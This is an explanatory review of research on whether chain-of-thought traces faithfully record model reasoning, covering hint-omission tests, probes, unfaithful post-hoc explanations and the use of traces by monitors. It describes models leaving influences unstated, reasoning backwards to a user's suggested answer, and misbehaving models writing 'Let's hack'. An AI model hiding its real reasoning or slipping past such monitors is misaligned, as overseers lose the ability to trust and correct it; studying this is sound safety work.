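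### Plans read as facts

Summaries are open to this kind of error partly because the instructions for writing them call for more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of these instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 called for decisions or next steps. The resulting summary mixes what happened with the summarizing model's suggestions for what should happen next, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

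In the AppWorld runs, an automatic check that tends to overcount unsupported entries found that 67.7% of the "to do" entries had no source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, and the model wrote new ones each time, so they were not parts of one lasting plan.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. No result supported 22 of those entries, and results contradicted another 3. Min and Chen don't report how often successful runs also carried out unsupported entries, so these figures can't show that such entries cause failures.

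Removing the entries provides better evidence. Min and Chen's *source-judged compaction* uses a second model to check each entry and delete any without a source. On AppWorld, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, and MiniMax-M3's share rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. The gains on OfficeBench were smaller, at 5.3 and 2.1 points.

Of the unsupported entries, 90.6% were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones, so deleting unsupported entries can remove state that a sufficient note would keep. The agents could usually tolerate the loss because the user's request stayed in the context and they could plan again from it. In one task, though, the filter deleted an entry that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the limit again from the request, but MiniMax-M3 did not, and it failed in two of its three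 runs.

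## Whether chain-of-thought is a complete record of model reasoning

The words a model writes before answering may not explain its answer, even if an observer can read all of them. Many researchers treat them as if they did. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought also presented it as a way of interpreting the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

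The argument that a trace is a complete record has four premises:

1. The model's answer depends on its state.
2. That state passes through the text.
3. The words mean to a human reader what they mean for the model.
4. No important computation goes unworded.

If all four hold, a careful reader of the trace could find every factor that made a difference to the answer.

The premise that state passes through the text is true by definition for an ordinary model, because only the text carries information from one pass to the next. But that text is the whole context, and the chain-of-thought is only one part of it. A remark in the user's question can influence the answer without the model mentioning it in its reasoning.

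The weights also influence the answer, and the context doesn't list what the model learned in training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model trained to add chocolate to recipes, even when it didn't suit them. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, without mentioning chocolate, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers then suppressed activity inside the model that represented the biases it had learned to satisfy, and the answer became "vegetables".

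### The first tests

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for influences that models leave out of their explanations. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the written reasoning argued for the wrong option without mentioning the pattern. Similarly, the shoppers who judged identical stockings didn't mention position when they explained their choices.

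This refuted the claim that a chain-of-thought always includes every cause of the model's answer, but it didn't show whether the written steps affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the steps. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged about four sentences.

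In one test, researchers cut off each chain-of-thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain-of-thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model could evidently answer most of the science questions without it.

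In another test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The model was clearly following its written reasoning here, including the error.

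Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of the trace came from its words or only from the extra computation of writing more tokens. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no improvement over having no trace. They then had another model, which couldn't see the question, reword the start of each trace. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing.

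Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models also relied less on the reasoning when the sums were easier.

If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove a sentence from its chain of thought, the result is hard to interpret. The model may never have used the sentence, or it may have used it but had another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models have such backups, with a different route taking over when researchers block one. If changing a step does change the answer, the step mattered, but other things may have mattered too. So none of these tests could establish that a trace was complete.

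### Which sentences change the answer

Newer models write much longer traces, and most of the sentences in them may make little difference. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each sentence separately. It used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard mathematics problems, which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

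For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. Each continuation ran to a final answer. From the runs that started before the sentence, they kept those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The sentence's importance is then the divergence between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{without } S} \parallel p_{\text{with } S}\big).$$

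If only two answers are possible and the correct one appears in 20% of runs without the sentence and 80% with it, the sentence's importance is about 0.83.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did, although calculations were the most common kind of sentence. The calculations may still have been necessary. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a necessary step, such as a long multiplication, may leave the chance of success unchanged because the model always gets it right. If someone removes the multiplication, the model does it again.

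One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary ones, so the model's first idea was 5 × 4 = 20. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell over the next few sentences. In the 13th sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs

$$\lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19$$

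binary digits. Much later, the model worked out why 20 was wrong: the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

Making the model answer immediately after the 13th sentence would not have shown that sentence's importance, because the model had chosen the right method but had not yet applied it. The truncation test has the same weakness, so it can make a useful sentence appear to have no effect.

Even resampling can understate a sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often bring back an idea after researchers remove it, sometimes many sentences later. It proposes a measure that counts only runs in which the idea never returns.

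Some correct answers seem to depend little on the text before them. Bachmann and colleagues examined correct solutions to AIME competition problems that a model solved only some of the time. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions, the chance of success stayed close to zero until very late, which they attribute almost entirely to lucky guesses. For the much larger Qwen3-32B, the figure was 0%.

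### Whether the words mean what they seem to

The argument also assumes that a trace means the same to the model as to a person reading it. Two findings support this. The model did as well as before in the rewording test, which preserved little but the ordinary meaning of the text. Separately trained models can also continue from each other's traces, which would be difficult if each used a private code.

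Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect current models' reasoning to be readable because models first learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. But they warn that nothing guarantees this will last. Later training often rewards only correct answers, which gives a model little reason to keep its reasoning readable.

Other experiments show that good answers don't require meaningful reasoning traces. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. Those models had unusual training, so the studies don't show how ordinary models behave.

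Readers can probably trust the numbers and plans in a trace more than the model's remarks about itself. If a model writes "so *x* = 13" and then uses 13, readers can see that the number was used as expected, but if it writes "I need to recall this term", they can't similarly check from the rest of the trace whether it needed to.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Most of the evidence that chain-of-thought is an incomplete record concerns causes that never appear in the trace. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether a model that followed the hint also mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

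In a similar study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues also cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. Training a model to reason may therefore make its traces more complete. But the two studies' figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the hints and on what counts as mentioning them.

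A model's chain of thought may omit a hint because the hint didn't change the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers C in 20% of runs without a hint and 60% of runs with one. If the hint never turns the model away from C, it made the difference in only two thirds of the hinted runs that ended in C. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it made the difference would leave it out of the other third, and a simple count would wrongly treat those runs as omissions, so a fair score has to correct for them.

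*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that researchers had run such tests almost entirely on proprietary models or on a single family of open ones. Mehta (2025) used more than 9,000 test cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and concluded that models systematically underreport what influenced them.

Zaman and Srivastava regard a missing hint as a sign that a trace is incomplete rather than unfaithful. They applied other tests to the traces that hint tests had flagged, and in some models more than half of these counted as faithful on another measure. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget. These results are a good reason not to dismiss a trace because it leaves out a hint, but the trace is still incomplete, since a reader can't tell from it whether the hint mattered.

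### Methods that differ from the stated ones

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for causes of its output that its chain-of-thought might omit. They built a stand-in for the model from parts that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which parts led to a given output. Then they suppressed the matching activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

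To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain-of-thought, but a model could write the same steps beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. If so, its explanations wouldn't necessarily describe its own method.

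They also compared chains-of-thought for two harder calculations. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 and reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423. In that problem, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine, but its written steps presented 4 as the result of the calculation. When the user suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to reach that answer instead.

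These examples are selected successes. The researchers found the method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does. The examples show that a model's written method can differ from its internal one, but not how often.

Sometimes a reader can tell from the text alone that something is missing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly writes 16 for the longest side of a right triangle, then uses the correct length, 13, when adding up the perimeter, without comment. Anyone following the written steps would have reached the wrong perimeter. The model must have corrected the length in a computation it never put into words.

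### Predicting the answer before it appears

The newest studies look for a model's answer in its hidden activations before the model writes it. They use a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from those activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large open models from 2025, would finally choose.

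At each point in a trace, they compared the probe with two other methods. In one, the model had to answer immediately. In the other, a second model read the text so far and judged whether the first model had settled on an answer. They used MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start, while the model reading the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how steeply accuracy rose for the probe and for the text-reading model. A gap near zero means that both rose at about the same rate.

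| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Harder questions almost eliminated the gap for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved it for GPT-OSS-120B.

On one of the easier questions, about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On a question about Python, by contrast, the text and the probe's prediction changed together. The probe favoured an answer that suits Python 2 until the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

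Much of the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote on easy questions added little to accuracy. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the text. The model reading it had instructions to answer "N/A" unless the reasoning so far was enough to predict the final choice, which discouraged it from solving the problem itself. Anyone who knows the subject can predict the answer to an easy question from the question alone, and the probe could have used similar information.

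An early favourite is not necessarily a final decision. A student who is 90% sure may still check her work and sometimes change her mind. In 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Such moments were therefore still about half as common in the steadily confident traces as in the rest, although Boppana and colleagues write that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. The researchers also found that shifts in the probe did not consistently come before or after changes of direction in the text.

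### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that this does not show whether the model uses it. In the rhyme experiments, for instance, Ma and Rui found that two large models barely used the information about the rhyme at the line break.

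To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations just before each model began to reason, and averaged them separately for questions that it went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

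$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in that direction. The measure of success is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. It was at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Written reasoning generally helped most on the logic puzzles, so the models had probably not worked out many of those answers in advance.

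Next, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model reasoned. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. In one case, a model that had previously answered a sports question correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

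So the direction can influence the answer. But the researchers applied the push during the reasoning and didn't change the earlier activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the model relied on the answer the probe had found at the start. Pushes in unrelated directions also reversed many answers, because a badly disturbed model guesses, which reverses half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. In a reasoning model, pushes in either direction rarely changed the answer.

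Another of their experiments shows that an answer the model has already formed can still depend on the text. On the anachronism questions, the probe was almost perfect, and replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers, so the models mostly didn't need a written trace. Yet replacing the trace with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model.

### Necessary, sufficient and incomplete

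A trace can drive the answer and still leave out a cause, because the missing cause may act through the trace. Suppose a company asks a model which of two suppliers will cost less over three years. Alder charges £100 in the first year and Northgate £102. The request also mentions that the director likes Northgate. The model writes:

> Alder may raise prices by 5% a year: 100 + 105 + 110.25 = 315.25. Northgate may raise them by 1%: 102 + 103.02 + 104.05 = 309.07. Northgate is cheaper.

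Suppose without the remark about the director, the model would have assumed a 2% rise for both suppliers. Alder would then have cost £306.04 and Northgate £312.16, and the model would have recommended Alder.

The written steps are causally necessary for the answer. If someone changes Alder's 5% to 1% before the model finishes, Alder's total falls to £303.01 and the recommendation changes. The steps are also sufficient for reaching the answer. A stranger who sees only the two totals and has never heard of the director will choose Northgate, as the model does.

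Even so, they are not a complete record, because they don't mention the remark that led to the uneven price rises. An auditor might find those assumptions odd but couldn't tell from the working where they came from. The full context includes the remark, but nothing there marks it as a cause. To find out, she would have to delete the remark and run the model again several times.

In this example, the state does pass through the text, and the words mean what they seem to mean. The argument still fails because the model never wrote down the step from the remark to the price assumptions. Reading the text more carefully can't fix that, and neither can the model's ability to resume perfectly from the same text.

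### What an incomplete trace is good for

Barez and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't rely on a chain-of-thought alone to interpret a model. They are most concerned about medicine, law and self-driving cars, where a convincing explanation could hide the real reason for a decision. They don't object to using chains-of-thought to communicate or solve problems. They also discuss the opposing view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case but gives a textbook argument for it, a doctor can still check the argument. The argument may help her judge the diagnosis, but she won't learn from it that the model relies on copying.

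In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in a model's changing hidden states. Wang compares this view with two others: that the written steps are the reasoning, and that models benefit mostly from extra computation, whatever form it takes. The strongest evidence would come from experiments that keep the amount of computation fixed and change only the text or only the hidden states. Wang treats probe results alone as only suggestive, and finds that few experiments separate the three views cleanly.

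Wang accepts that the text can carry the reasoning when a system makes the answer depend on it, for example by having a separate program execute the written steps. Early tests by Lanham and colleagues suggest that this can also happen in ordinary text. On algebra problems, the written steps raised accuracy by 15 points, and a mistake in them often changed the answer. Giving the model extra tokens as a row of dots didn't help. These results come from one 2023 model, and Wang cites other work in which meaningless tokens did help.

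The disagreement is partly about what counts as "reasoning". Finding out how the model chose its next word requires studying the activations, but reading the chain of thought can show a lot about what the model had worked out by the 13th sentence.

Korbak and colleagues defend reading the text for a more limited purpose, which is to have an automated monitor flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. They agree that the written reasoning is incomplete, but argue that when a model reasons at length, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upwards through the layers during a pass, so the model has to write a token to bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

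If each layer performs one step, a model with 48 layers, like the one Bogdan and colleagues studied, can take at most 48 dependent steps before some result has to pass through the text. This limits the length of an unwritten chain of steps but not how much the model computes in parallel within those steps, which is why the two paths for adding 36 and 59 could go unwritten.

Korbak and colleagues separate tasks that a model can't do without writing from tasks on which it only tends to write. They expect monitoring to be more reliable when writing is necessary, and the results on GPQA-Diamond are consistent with this. Even when writing is optional, models that misbehave have often stated their intention openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

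A monitor doesn't need a full explanation to be useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, that a monitor finds a suspicious statement in 70% of those, and that it also flags 1% of harmless runs. Then

$$P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.7}{0.01 \times 0.7 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.41.$$

A flag raises the probability from 1% to 41%, so a flagged run is well worth checking. Without a flag, it falls only to about 0.3%. The transcript is better evidence for what it contains than for what it omits, which was also Karl Duncker's opinion of people who think aloud.

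The case for monitoring traces is compatible with the case against treating them as explanations, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and changes in training or design could make traces less informative. The researchers recommend that developers measure how well monitoring works on each new model and publish the results.

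Those measurements will need repeating for new models, because a problem that one model has to work through in writing may be one that its successor can solve before writing anything. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their text for the same questions, and Boppana and colleagues could predict answers to MMLU-Redux earlier in the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller ones.
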